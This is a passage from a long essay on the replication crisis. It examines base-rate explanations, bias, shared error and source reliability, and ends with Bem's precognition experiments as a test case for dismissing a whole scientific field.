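Researchers who test long shots are still partly to blame, since they could have demanded stronger evidence. Particle physicists search huge datasets for unexpected bumps, most of which are flukes, and they announce a discovery only when chance would produce such a result about once in 3 million tests. Bird accepts the comparison. He suggests that a community's acceptance of a 5% threshold might itself count as a questionable research practice, because a lower threshold would mean larger studies and fewer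 publications. In his abstract for the Phil Stat Forum (2021), he called the "unthinking application" of significance testing a leading cause of failed replications. His argument therefore defends individual researchers better than it defends their discipline's conventions.

In *Failed replications only to be expected* (2018), an article for psychologists, Bird concedes that a much stricter threshold may not be practical in psychology. The alternative is to keep the current methods and treat each new result as highly fallible until someone repeats it. This would be reasonable if researchers, journalists and policymakers actually treated new results that way.

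### Objections to Bird

Charles Twardy, who says he is going by the abstract, objects in *Misunderstanding the replication crisis* that Bird "merely states the problem". He argues that Ioannidis had already shown that testing mostly false hypotheses leads to mostly false findings, and that calling surprise at this a fallacy does not make the findings any truer. Twardy is right that the arithmetic was not new. Bird's contribution is to separate the complaint that a field's findings are unreliable from the complaint that its researchers are incompetent. People run the two together, but competent researchers can produce unreliable findings.

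Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, raises two more detailed objections. The first is that Bird treats all the hypotheses in a discipline as if they had a single base rate. Between 1965 and 1980, for example, researchers published 26 trials of whether antibiotics prevent complications after colon surgery. By 1971, the first five had given strong evidence that they do, so later trials tested a hypothesis that was probably true. A link found in an exploratory search through health records starts with much less support.

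Autzen shows how much this matters using base rates that Ioannidis suggested for different kinds of research. With 80% power and no bias, 94% of positive findings from randomized trials are true if half the hypotheses are, compared with 62% in exploratory epidemiology if one hypothesis in eleven is true. In searches that test huge numbers of possible links, where perhaps one in 1,001 is real and power is only 20%, 0.4% of positive findings are true. Bird could reply that he means the average base rate, but then he would have to show how common each kind of research is and that the average is low enough to explain the failures, which he has not done.

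Autzen also objects that Bird's model leaves out bias, although researchers have documented many studies in which authors changed, added or dropped a main outcome partway through. Bird admits that such practices contribute to failed replications but says there is not yet enough evidence to compare them with his own explanation. He also argues that publication bias cannot be the root cause, because hiding negative results does not make any positive result false. That is correct for unpublished studies but not for p-hacking, which creates new false positives.

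The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects the comparison with medical screening. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, argue that base rates and the share of positive findings that are true are irrelevant to evaluating a statistical test. Mayo (2019) titles a section "Positive Predictive Value: Fine for Luggage". Airport guards can sensibly ask what share of the bags they flag contain something dangerous. But a hypothesis about gratitude is not drawn at random from a pool of psychologists' ideas, and belonging to a pool of mostly false ideas is not evidence against it. On Mayo's view, a claim earns support by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Spanos (2010) also calls the medical analogy misleading, since the standard theory of significance testing does not assign probabilities to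 hypotheses.

The two invented fields support Mayo's point that the share of true findings is a bad measure of how well researchers work. Their positive findings are equally likely to be true, yet one field tests its ideas far better. Her objection is less persuasive when someone has to decide what to believe. A reader who knows nothing about a particular finding except that Professor S tests mostly hypotheses that are unlikely to be true would be unwise to ignore that fact. Bird adds that even statisticians who refuse to assign probabilities to hypotheses may consider where a hypothesis came from before they accept a single significant result.

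### Cognitive and social psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* reported successful replications of about 50% of the findings tested from cognitive psychology, which studies processes such as memory and attention, but only about 25% of those from social psychology. One possible explanation is that social psychologists do worse research. Another, which Brent Wilson and John Wixted proposed in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology* (2018), is that they test riskier ideas. According to Ulrich and Miller, Wilson and Wixted estimated that 20% of the effects tested in cognitive psychology are real, compared with 9% in social psychology. Wilson and Wixted did not regard this as a criticism of social psychologists, since a field may reasonably prefer risky ideas that would be important if true.

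Those base rates explain only part of the gap. If the original studies and the replications all had 50% power and there was no bias, about 36% of cognitive findings and 26% of social findings would replicate. With 80% power, the rates would be about 65% and 50%. The difference is 10 to 15 percentage points in either case, but the observed difference was about 25. Cognitive psychologists often measure each participant many times, which increases power and may explain some of the rest. More p-hacking in social psychology could also contribute.

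The estimates are also doubtful. According to Replication Index's *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates*, Wilson and Wixted based their estimate on how often a replication's effect went in the opposite direction from the original. When there is no real effect, this should happen half the time. It happened in about 25% of the social psychology replications, so they inferred that about 50% of the original findings were false positives. But a weak study of a real effect can also produce a reversal by chance. If every effect were real and the replications had about 10% power, 25% of them would still reverse direction, so the reversals can't show how many hypotheses were false.

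Wilson and Wixted have since made a case themselves for low power as a cause of failed replications. Their 2023 paper, *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, describes a field in which half the hypotheses are true, studies have 50% power and nobody p-hacks. In that field, 91% of significant findings are true, but only 58% would replicate by the methods of the 2015 project, because the replication teams chose their sample sizes using the original estimates, which were too large. If the effects are also slightly smaller in the replications, the rate falls to 45%. Wilson and Wixted assumed a base rate of 50% because nobody knows the real one, but 50% is far above the 9% and 20% they had estimated five years earlier.

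They tested this model on the replications that found no significant effect. About half of the new estimates should point in the original direction if all of those original findings were false, and about 85% should if the model is right. In fact, 73% did. This suggests that the failures included many real effects that the replications were too small to detect, along with more false positives than the model allows.

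All these calculations assume that an effect is either real or exactly zero. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) reexamines that assumption. If writing about a favor adds two cents to the average donation, the gratitude hypothesis is technically true, but almost no replication would detect the effect and few people would care about it. Replication Index recommends that researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as no effect. Until they do, they can agree about all of a field's data and still disagree about whether its hypotheses are mostly false.

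### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The ratio of negative to positive results can help distinguish a field that tests long-shot hypotheses from one that uses careless methods. The long-shot field gets about 950 negative results for every 100 positive ones, while the careless field gets only about 110. Readers can't see this difference if journals publish only positive findings.

Ingre and Nilsonne tried to estimate how many negative results in psychology go unpublished, using the 36% replication rate of the 2015 project. They considered base rates of true hypotheses between 5% and 20% the most plausible. At those rates, researchers without bias would get positive results in only 8% to 14% of their tests, but more than 90% of published psychology papers report positive findings. To produce such a literature, researchers would have to obtain between 55 and 98 negative results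 for each negative result they published.

A low base rate can therefore explain why findings fail to replicate, but not why nearly all published findings are positive. If psychologists test mostly false hypotheses, they must be discarding an enormous number of negative results. If they mostly do so by reanalyzing each study until it gives a positive result, as Nelson and colleagues suspect, psychology is more like the careless field. Ingre and Nilsonne's method cannot show whether they do, because it counts discarded studies and discarded analyses the same way.

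Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known, provide a more direct estimate. In the comparison by Scheel and colleagues, 44% of them supported their first hypothesis. Even with perfect power and no bias, about 41% of the hypotheses would have to be true to produce that result, which is four times Bird's figure. These hypotheses may not be typical, since some researchers use the format to retest published claims, which are more likely to be true than new ideas. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a base rate of 10% across psychology.

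Researchers can also look for bias directly by comparing studies' original plans with the published papers. If authors often switched outcomes or left out measures, *u* is above zero whatever the base rate. The comparison also shows which papers have the problem.

The best test would be to remove the bias and see whether the replication rate rises. If both invented fields enforced preregistration, the rate would stay at 49% in the long-shot field but rise to 82% in the careless one. A real reform might also lead researchers to choose safer ideas, which would raise the replication rate for a different reason. To check for this, outside forecasters could estimate how likely each hypothesis is to be true before anyone collects data. Wilson and Wixted note that people are surprisingly good at predicting which experiments will replicate. If preregistered findings replicated more often than ordinary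 ones that the forecasters had considered equally plausible, safer ideas would be an unlikely explanation.

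## How much a finding from a distrusted field is worth

Step 4 of the argument for dismissal goes from "findings like this one are often false" to "this finding gives no reason to believe its claim". That inference holds only if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The bias term *u*, the share of negative results that researchers turn into positive ones, shows when the ratio is 1.

### The likelihood ratio of a positive finding

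With power 1 − β and significance level α, dividing the probability of a positive finding when the hypothesis is true by its probability when the hypothesis is false gives

likelihood ratio = (1 − β + uβ) ÷ (α + u(1 − α)).

The table shows how one positive finding changes the probability of a claim that the reader considered 10% likely beforehand. It assumes 95% power and a 5% significance level.

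| Bias (*u*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 42% |
| 0.28 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

In the invented careless field, *u* was 0.28. A reader who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then sees a positive finding from that field, should still think the claim is probably false, but two and a half times as likely to be true as before. Step 4 wrongly treats thinking a claim is probably false as the same as having no reason to believe it.

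The ratio reaches 1 only in the last row of the table, where researchers turn every negative result into a positive one. This holds at other levels of power too, because the numerator exceeds the denominator by (1 − *u*) × (power − α). That difference is above zero whenever researchers report at least some negative results honestly and a significant result is more likely when the effect is real than when it isn't. Distrust short of that extreme supports discounting a finding, but dismissing it requires the stronger claim that the field would have reported the same result whether or not it was true.

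Some fields may come close. If the careless field also had only 30% power, its ratio would fall to 1.6, and a positive finding would raise belief in a claim from 10% to 15%.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) used this formula against Ioannidis in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*. They calculated that, at 80% power, a bias of 10% cuts the ratio from 16 to 5.7, and a bias of 30% cuts it to 2.6. With 30% bias and 95% power, the ratio cannot exceed 3.2, however strict the significance level. They concluded that Ioannidis had built a model in which no study could surprise or convince anyone, and that his conclusion about false findings followed from this assumption.

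They also thought that Ioannidis's single number for bias, *u*, combines practices that do different amounts of harm. Suppose a trial finds that a heart drug has no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but improves heart function (p = 0.001). If the researchers play down the result on deaths and stress heart function, what they tell readers about heart function is still true. They would do more harm by manipulating the data until the drug seemed to prevent deaths, because they would then be telling readers something false.

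They also complained that the model treats p = 0.04 and p = 0.0001 alike. For an unbiased study with 80% power, they calculated a ratio of 2.7 when the p-value is exactly 0.05 and 99 when it is exactly 0.001. A reader who knows the p-value can therefore judge a finding more accurately than by reducing confidence in every finding from the field by the same amount. Knowing the p-value helps less if the researchers searched for the result, although searching produces a p-value of 0.04 much more easily than one of 0.001.

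In the debate over *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis replied that many studies have documented bias and that leaving it out of the calculation does not remove it. He added that a finding can become more than 50% credible only if the bias, *u*, is smaller than the odds of the claim before the study. A claim with a 10% probability before the study has odds of 0.11. With 95% power and a 5% significance level, the limit on *u* falls to about 0.06. A fairly small amount of bias can therefore stop a single study from making an unlikely claim probable, but it would take far more to make the study worthless.

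### Checking dismissal against the replication record

In SCORE, 49% of published findings replicated. If a typical hypothesis in social science had a 10% chance of being true, and the studies testing it carried no information, then 10% of published findings would be true and about 12% should replicate, including a few false ones that replicate by chance.

At least one of the two beliefs must be wrong, and the reader learns something from the paper whichever it is. If the studies are uninformative, about half of the hypotheses researchers chose to test must already have been true. In that case, a psychologist's decision to test the gratitude hypothesis is itself a reason to put its probability above 10%. If researchers choose badly, their studies must have raised the share of true claims from 10% to about half, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 9.

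Published effect sizes can also be informative even when they are inflated. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalyzed data on 15 psychological phenomena that other researchers had measured both by pooling published studies and by running large replications in many laboratories. The published estimates were about three times as large as the replication estimates. But phenomena with larger published effects also tended to have larger effects in the replications (r = 0.72), and Lewis and colleagues point out that a worthless literature would show no such correlation. With only 15 phenomena, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.90. On their fitted line, a published effect of 0.39 standard deviations corresponds to a predicted replication effect of 0.13. Shrinking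 published effects in this way will usually bring a reader closer to the truth than taking them at face value, and is more informative than ignoring them.

Someone who wants to dismiss the field still has a reply, which is that the replications may have repeated the original mistakes.

### Shared error

If the writing task in the gratitude experiment raises donations only by putting students in a good mood, every laboratory that uses it will get the same misleading result, however honest its researchers are.

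Let *q* be the probability that a field's method yields positive results regardless of the truth. If the method is sound, each study has 95% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. After *n* studies, all positive,

likelihood ratio = (q + (1 − q) × 0.95ⁿ) ÷ (q + (1 − q) × 0.05ⁿ).

The table compares a flaw that all the studies share with flaws that occur separately in each study, with *q* set at 0.2. The percentages are again for a claim that starts at 10%.

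| Positive studies | Ratio if the flaw is shared | Belief | Ratio if flaws are separate | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 34% | 16 | 64% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 33% | 64 | 88% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 27% | over 1 million | nearly 100% |

The two cases look identical with one study but differ once there is a second. If the flaw is shared, the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ *q*, which is 5 here, however many studies there are, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least *q*. A belief that starts at 10% can therefore never rise above 36%.

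Ten positive studies can be worth less than two, because sound studies sometimes fail. Even when a claim is true, a sound method with 95% power gives ten successes in a row only 60% of the time, while a broken method that always gives a positive result does so every time. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out several cases of this kind. In one, witnesses to a crime pick a suspect out of a police line-up 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if innocent. But there is a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. The paper connects this result to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges had condemned him.

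Shared error is the best argument for ignoring a field, and the point about replication rates does not refute it. But it still does not easily justify dismissing the field's findings. If the probability *q* that the field's method is broken is 0.2, one study triples the reader's odds that the claim is true. To keep those odds from ever rising by more than a factor of about 1.1, however many studies are published, *q* would have to be 0.9, which means the critic must be nearly certain that the method is broken.

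A poor replication record can't make us certain that a field's methods produce positive results whatever the truth. Findings from such methods should replicate every time, and about half of the SCORE papers failed to replicate. Those failures are good evidence for step 1, but they also suggest that the methods can produce negative results when researchers preregister and report honestly. Someone who cites failed replications against a field therefore can't also assume that its methods always produce positive results. The worry about shared error applies best to findings that replicate reliably, where it gets the least attention.

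The remedy is to test the claim with a different method. Suppose a charity sends some of its donors a small unexpected gift and compares what they give afterwards with what the other donors give. If this method has an independent 20% chance of being broken, one positive result from it and one from the writing task together give a ratio of 16 and a belief of 64%, which is higher than even a thousand repetitions of the writing task alone could produce.

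### Partly reliable witnesses

So far *u* and *q* have been fixed numbers, but a real reader is unsure how far to trust a field, and each new finding is also evidence about that. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002) proposed a simple model of this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. A source is either fully reliable, and reports that a claim is true only when it is, or a randomizer, whose reports are unrelated to whether the claim is true. The reader doesn't know which, and uses each report to revise both belief in the claim and trust in the source.

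Suppose the claim starts with a 10% probability of being true, each source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and a randomizer gives a positive report half the time. With each additional independent report that the claim is true, the two beliefs change as follows.

| Positive reports | Belief in the claim | Trust in the first source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
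| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

The source loses most of its credibility after the first report, because a randomizer is much more likely than a reliable source to endorse an improbable claim. But the report also makes the claim more probable. A reader who trusts social psychology less after reading a strange finding may be right to do so, and should still believe the finding a little more than before.

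Trust then recovers as other sources agree. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in people's actual judgments. Their participants lowered their trust again when they learned that the sources had all attended the same bad school, which is the right response because the sources might share an error.

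This recovery isn't possible for someone who truly dismisses a field, because if each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 1, a hundred of them together still have a ratio of 1. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, describes a group of theorems usually taken to show that, under certain conditions, agreement between reports adds nothing unless each report already supports the claim by itself. People who say that a psychology study tells them nothing, but who would change their minds after ten independent studies, are therefore discounting the field's findings rather than dismissing them.

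In the example, two positive reports from a single source have a ratio of 5, compared with 9 for reports from two sources. But Bovens and Hartmann showed that a second report from the same source can be worth more than a report from a new one. If a randomizer would rarely give a positive report, a source that gives two is probably not a randomizer. This requires a randomizer that gives positive reports less than half the time. In psychology, where over 90% of published papers report positive findings, an untrustworthy laboratory would presumably report them almost always, so a second laboratory is the better check.

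They also found cases in which a second positive result lowers belief in a theory. Suppose a theory predicts several effects, each with a 30% chance of occurring if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. All are tested with one instrument, which has an even chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive result 90% of the time, whether or not the effect occurs. One positive result raises the theory's probability from 10% to 12%. A second lowers it to 11%, still slightly above where it started, because the reader now has more reason to suspect that the instrument is unreliable.

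Surprising reports can also be the more convincing ones. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines reasoning of the form "too odd not to be true". If two independent witnesses, each with an even chance of being reliable, name the same culprit from 10 equally likely suspects, that person is about 93% likely to be guilty. With 100 suspects, the accusation starts out ten times less plausible, but the probability of guilt is 99% once both witnesses make it, because two people guessing at random would rarely pick the same name out of 100. Most psychology findings are not drawn from so many possibilities. "Gratitude makes people more generous" is one of two or three possible answers, so careless laboratories could easily agree on it.

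The model's weak point is that it treats unreliable sources as randomizers, which Claveau objects to in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. According to Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Claveau instead models a biased source that always gives positive reports, much like the broken method in the shared-error calculation. Osimani and Landes model a source that is biased only some of the time, and find yet other conditions under which repeating a study is better than varying it. The value of agreement between sources depends on how they would go wrong, which a replication rate does not measure.

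### Mrs Stewart's card guessing

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied the argument from error to an extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). In an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy, with a one in five chance of guessing each correctly by luck. She identified 9,410 cards correctly in 37,100 trials, when the number expected by chance was 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77.

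That is almost 26 standard deviations more than chance predicts. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times less probable under chance than under the hypothesis that she had a real ability to guess right 25.36% of the time, her actual success rate. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, nobody could reasonably go on doubting telepathy. Jaynes gave it odds of one in ten billion beforehand, and a factor that large would far outweigh them.

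But other things could have produced the report. Someone may have recorded the guesses wrongly, left out Mrs Stewart's bad days or invented the data, or she may have been looking in a small mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", intended or not. They can account for 9,410 correct guesses about as well as telepathy. Suppose that, before seeing the report, a reader gives deception one chance in 1,000 and telepathy one in a million.

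| Explanation | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.9% | almost 0 |
| Deception or error | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Telepathy | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The data rule out chance as an explanation, and nearly all of its probability shifts to deception. The data were equally likely under telepathy and deception, so telepathy is still 1,000 times less probable than deception. Another 37,100 trials under the same conditions would not change that ratio. The ceiling of 1 ÷ *q* applies here too, with *q* at one in 1,000.

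Jaynes goes further and writes that such evidence "has the opposite effect on our state of belief" from the one its advocates want. He quotes Laplace, who thought that people who tell of miracles reduce belief in them. Jaynes is right if he means that readers end up believing in deception, but they need not believe in telepathy less than before. In the table, telepathy has become 1,000 times more probable. Jaynes's own formula gives this result whenever deception and telepathy explain the data equally well, as he assumes. With these starting beliefs, telepathy would become less probable only if deception predicted the data more than 1,000 times better than telepathy did. That could happen if, for example, a real telepath would be expected to get nearly every card right, while a careful cheat would aim for only one in four.

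The argument goes back to David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748). Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Jaynes puts the same condition in numerical form, requiring the combined probability of every kind of deception to be lower than the probability of telepathy.

Hume's argument is much weaker against ordinary science, where people sometimes use it. Even with the same one in 1,000 chance of deception, the evidence could raise the probability of the gratitude hypothesis from 10% to 99%. A small chance of error justifies rejecting a claim only if the claim was even less likely to begin with, and hardly any claims in social psychology are as improbable as telepathy.

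Hume's test can also lead people to reject true claims. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and they changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to examine. Similarly, when Jaynes and a colleague announced a method of signal analysis that was orders of magnitude better than the standard one, other researchers did not believe them. They overcame the doubts by presenting many numerical analyses and giving away their programs, which ruled out deception because doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing.

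Readers can rarely make this kind of check from a published paper. Persi Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician, observed several experiments on paranormal powers and found that problems such as cheating and unconscious cues are hard to detect from the published record. Mayo, who quotes him on this in *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)*, thinks skeptics should name such flaws and not simply announce a low prior for telepathy. Jaynes's calculation can include both the flaws and the low prior, since each possible flaw enters it as a separate explanation.

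### When a report counts against its own claim

A report is evidence against its claim if the report is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of a measuring instrument with its scale reversed, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. They contrast Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson, in which a source can also be a systematic liar. If the reader thinks a source is right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, its "yes" is two-thirds as likely when the true answer is yes (40%) as when it is no (60%), and should lower the reader's belief that the answer is yes.

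A scientific field hardly ever meets this condition. With the same *u* for true and false hypotheses, the ratio falls below 1 only if power is lower than the significance level, which would mean that a real effect makes a positive result less likely. Otherwise, the ratio falls below 1 only if researchers distort their results more often when the hypothesis is false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* assumes that they don't, because researchers typically can't know which hypotheses are true. An interested party sometimes does know. A manufacturer whose private tests show that a product is harmful has more reason to pay for reassuring studies than one whose product is safe, so a sudden run of such studies could be a bad sign. Readers would then have reason to suspect the studies because of the sponsor and what it knew, whatever the researchers' discipline.

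A single statistically significant result can also be evidence against the effect the researchers were looking for. A study with 99% power to detect an effect of a given size will usually give a tiny p-value if the effect is that size. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in the predicted direction is only about half as likely in that case as it would be if there were no effect at all. A much smaller effect might still explain the result.

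People who say a claim is probably wrong because a social psychologist made it would be justified only if the field's findings reversed on replication more often than they held up. In SCORE's replications, findings held up more often than they reversed.

### Acting on a discounted finding

A likelihood ratio of 3 matters if it would change what someone does. Suppose a charity could print a letter asking donors to recall a favor. Printing costs $2,000, and if the gratitude hypothesis is true, the letter will bring in $10,000 after costs. Printing pays on average if the hypothesis is more than 17% likely to be true. At 10%, the charity should expect to lose $800. The discounted study raises the probability to 25%, at which the charity should expect to gain $1,000. A director who dismissed the study would not print the letter and would forgo that expected gain.

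Much lower probabilities matter when the possible harm is serious. For example, a study from a distrusted field might link a common infant painkiller to hearing loss. If a doctor thought the link was 1% likely beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to only about 3%. That may still be reason enough to prescribe an equally good alternative.

The same discount can make a finding useless to someone else. A doctoral student who wants to spend three years building on the gratitude study faces a 75% chance that the effect isn't real. If failure would waste those years, and the gain from success would only be about as large as that loss, the student should want better than even odds. An honest replication with 95% power would take much less work, and if it succeeded, it would raise the probability that the effect is real from 25% to 86%, provided that the two studies don't share a flaw.

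Nobody can replicate everything, however. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* notes that researchers have looked for a principled way to choose which findings to test because replication takes time and money. Readers have limited time too, and someone with no decision to make may sensibly skip a field whose individual studies are worth little. But choosing not to read a study doesn't justify telling someone who did read it that they learned nothing.

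## Parapsychology: a field most scientists reject outright

Parapsychologists study alleged psychic powers ("psi"), such as telepathy and precognition, the ability to sense future events. They run experiments, calculate p-values and publish in journals, yet most scientists give their positive findings no weight. If dismissing a whole field is ever reasonable, it should be reasonable here.

### Bem's experiments

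Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, ran familiar psychology experiments in reverse order. Practicing a list of words normally helps people recall them later. Bem gave students a memory test first, then had a computer randomly pick half the words for them to practice. He predicted that they would recall more of the words they were about to practice. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments of this kind with more than 1,000 participants. Eight gave significant results, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

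In Experiment 1, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students guessed right 53.1% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. With other pictures they scored 49.8%.

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) objected that Bem's analysis was partly exploratory, meaning he had looked for patterns as well as testing fixed predictions. They also thought his one-sided tests overstated the evidence. They reanalyzed his data using Bayes factors (likelihood ratios that allow for a range of possible effect sizes) and found the evidence for precognition "weak to nonexistent".

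To calculate a Bayes factor, Wagenmakers and colleagues had to assume how large the effect would be if precognition were real. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* (2011), Bem, Utts and Johnson called their assumption absurd because it gave a 57% probability to huge effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more. Parapsychologists mostly report effects of 0.2 to 0.3. Using a prior that favored small effects, Bem, Utts and Johnson got a Bayes factor of 13,669 in favor of precognition. Wagenmakers and colleagues replied that their own conclusion survived a robustness check, according to a summary of their paper in Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. Bem's side had the stronger argument about effect sizes, but no choice of prior corrects for exploratory analysis.

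Bem then turned to replications. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis first circulated in 2014, pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, and the Bayes factor was 5.1 × 10⁹. Without Bem's own experiments, the effect was 0.06 and the Bayes factor 3,853, so including them raised the Bayes factor more than a millionfold.

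### Parapsychology as a control group

Doctors testing a drug give some patients a placebo to see how many would recover anyway. In *Parapsychology*, Allan Crossman argues that science as a whole has a placebo group too. He took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Scott Alexander developed it in Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014). The argument runs:

1. Psychic phenomena do not exist.
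2. Parapsychologists follow the same standards as other scientists.
3. They still get positive results.
4. So scientists who follow ordinary standards can get positive results when there is nothing to find.

Anyone who dismisses parapsychology this way can no longer defend a finding in another field, such as one about gratitude, just by saying that it is statistically significant, peer-reviewed and supported by a meta-analysis, because all of that is also true of precognition. They have to show how much better the evidence for the gratitude finding is.

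Better statistics may not be enough to show that an effect is real. Alexander listed ten common proposals for improving science, including larger samples, replication and meta-analysis, and judged that Bem's meta-analysis met all but two (preregistration and large effects). Most of the ten guard against mistaking chance for an effect, but they do little about shared error, where an experiment produces the same misleading result every time.

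Alexander also criticized how both sides had used Bayes factors. Wagenmakers had put the odds against precognition at 10²⁰ to 1, and Bem replied that a Bayes factor of about 10⁹ should cut them to 10¹¹ to 1. Alexander pointed out that two more databases with the same Bayes factor would then make precognition almost certain, even though everyone could already predict that more studies of the same kind would give more positive results. But he thought 10²⁰ was overconfident too, because nobody would really go on blaming coincidence if every study in the meta-analysis were known to be flawless.

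### Is precognition known to be impossible?

The control-group argument is not circular, because most of the case against psychic powers comes from physics rather than from the methods under suspicion. Brains are made of the same particles as other matter, and physicists have measured the interactions between those particles with far greater precision than any psychology experiment achieves. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that these measurements leave no room for an unknown force strong enough to bend a spoon. Precognition would also require a future event to affect an earlier guess.

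Bem accepts that the lack of an explanation justifies demanding extraordinary evidence, but not that it justifies rejecting all evidence in advance. Scientists have often discovered phenomena decades or centuries before anyone could explain them. In the discussion of Crossman's essay, one commenter recalled that many people had rejected Newton's gravity as magic because it acted at a distance. Such examples are good reasons not to set the prior at zero.

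Someone with a very low prior can still learn from evidence. Another commenter on *Parapsychology* calculated that 332 independent results, each twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, would bring odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 against the claim down to even. Wagenmakers's odds of 10²⁰ to 1 would require only 67. But independent results are hard to get, because repeating one experiment can rule out luck without ruling out a flaw in the experiment.

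In *Feed the spinoff heuristic!* (2012), Carl Shulman suggested a test outside psychology journals, pointing out that someone with access to Bem's effect could use it to get rich. Students would guess today which of two curtains will hide an erotic picture, and tomorrow's share prices would determine where the picture appears.

If the guesses were independent and right 53.1% of the time, the majority of about 1,000 guesses would be right about 97% of the time. Collecting that many would take 56 students making 18 guesses each, which would cost $280 per prediction at the $5 Bem paid each participant. Even if the guesses were right only 51% of the time, the majority of about 10,000 would be about as accurate, at a cost of less than $3,000.

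Nobody is known to have made money this way. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds, since few people may have tried, and some believers say that psychic powers fade when people try to control them. But if 33 laboratories could detect the effect with student volunteers, an investment fund could afford to look for it. This objection applies only to fields whose findings someone could profit from.

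Crossman also mentions that some topics once considered part of parapsychology turned out to be real and to have ordinary physical causes. If successful topics leave a field, the ones that remain will make its researchers' work look worse than it was. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, early parapsychologists uncovered the unreliability of eyewitness testimony and helped pioneer randomization and blinding. Psychology now gets the credit for this work. It shows that parapsychologists can make true discoveries, though it doesn't make telepathy any more plausible.

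### Are the standards the same?

Even Bem's critics said his work met the standards of experimental psychology, and some thought this the most troubling thing about it. Parapsychologists have been ahead of psychologists in some respects. For example, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early form of Registered Reports from 1976 to 1992, decades before any psychology journal did.

A study could meet psychology's standards in 2011 and still be p-hacked, however. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) attributes Bem's results to questionable practices. Other critics called them too good to be true because eight of his nine experiments gave significant results, more than experiments of that size should have produced. Bem's later meta-analysis strengthens this objection. If the true effect is 0.09, as it estimates, nine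 experiments of about the size he ran would give eight or more significant results roughly once in 10,000 tries. Bem and colleagues also give a second estimate of 0.20, based on the pattern of significant p-values, which would make his results much less surprising. They also say that he reported two to four analyses of each experiment, all of which supported the same conclusions.

The quality of the replications is doubtful too. Alexander searched the list of 90 experiments for peer-reviewed exact replications and found only seven. Three showed large positive effects, two showed almost no effect, and two showed large negative effects. He also mocked Bem for listing a 2004 study as an exact replication when Bem's own article appeared seven years later. This criticism is unfair, because Bem had been giving his materials to other researchers since 2000. In *We should have seen this coming*,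 Schwarzkopf (2014) notes that most replications by researchers skeptical of precognition failed.

Parapsychologists may also differ from other scientists in skill and incentives. Ken Arromdee, a commenter on Alexander's essay, suggested that people who believe in psychic powers may be more gullible or careless. Alexander conceded that most parapsychologists are probably not as good as other researchers and said he meant "control group" as a metaphor. Parapsychologists' careers also depend more on positive results, because one who disproves psychic powers has nothing left to study, while a psychologist who finds that gratitude has no effect on generosity can study something else about gratitude. Step 2 is therefore only roughly true. Parapsychology shows that ordinary methods can produce false positives, but not exactly how often they do so in other fields.

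### How often parapsychologists succeed

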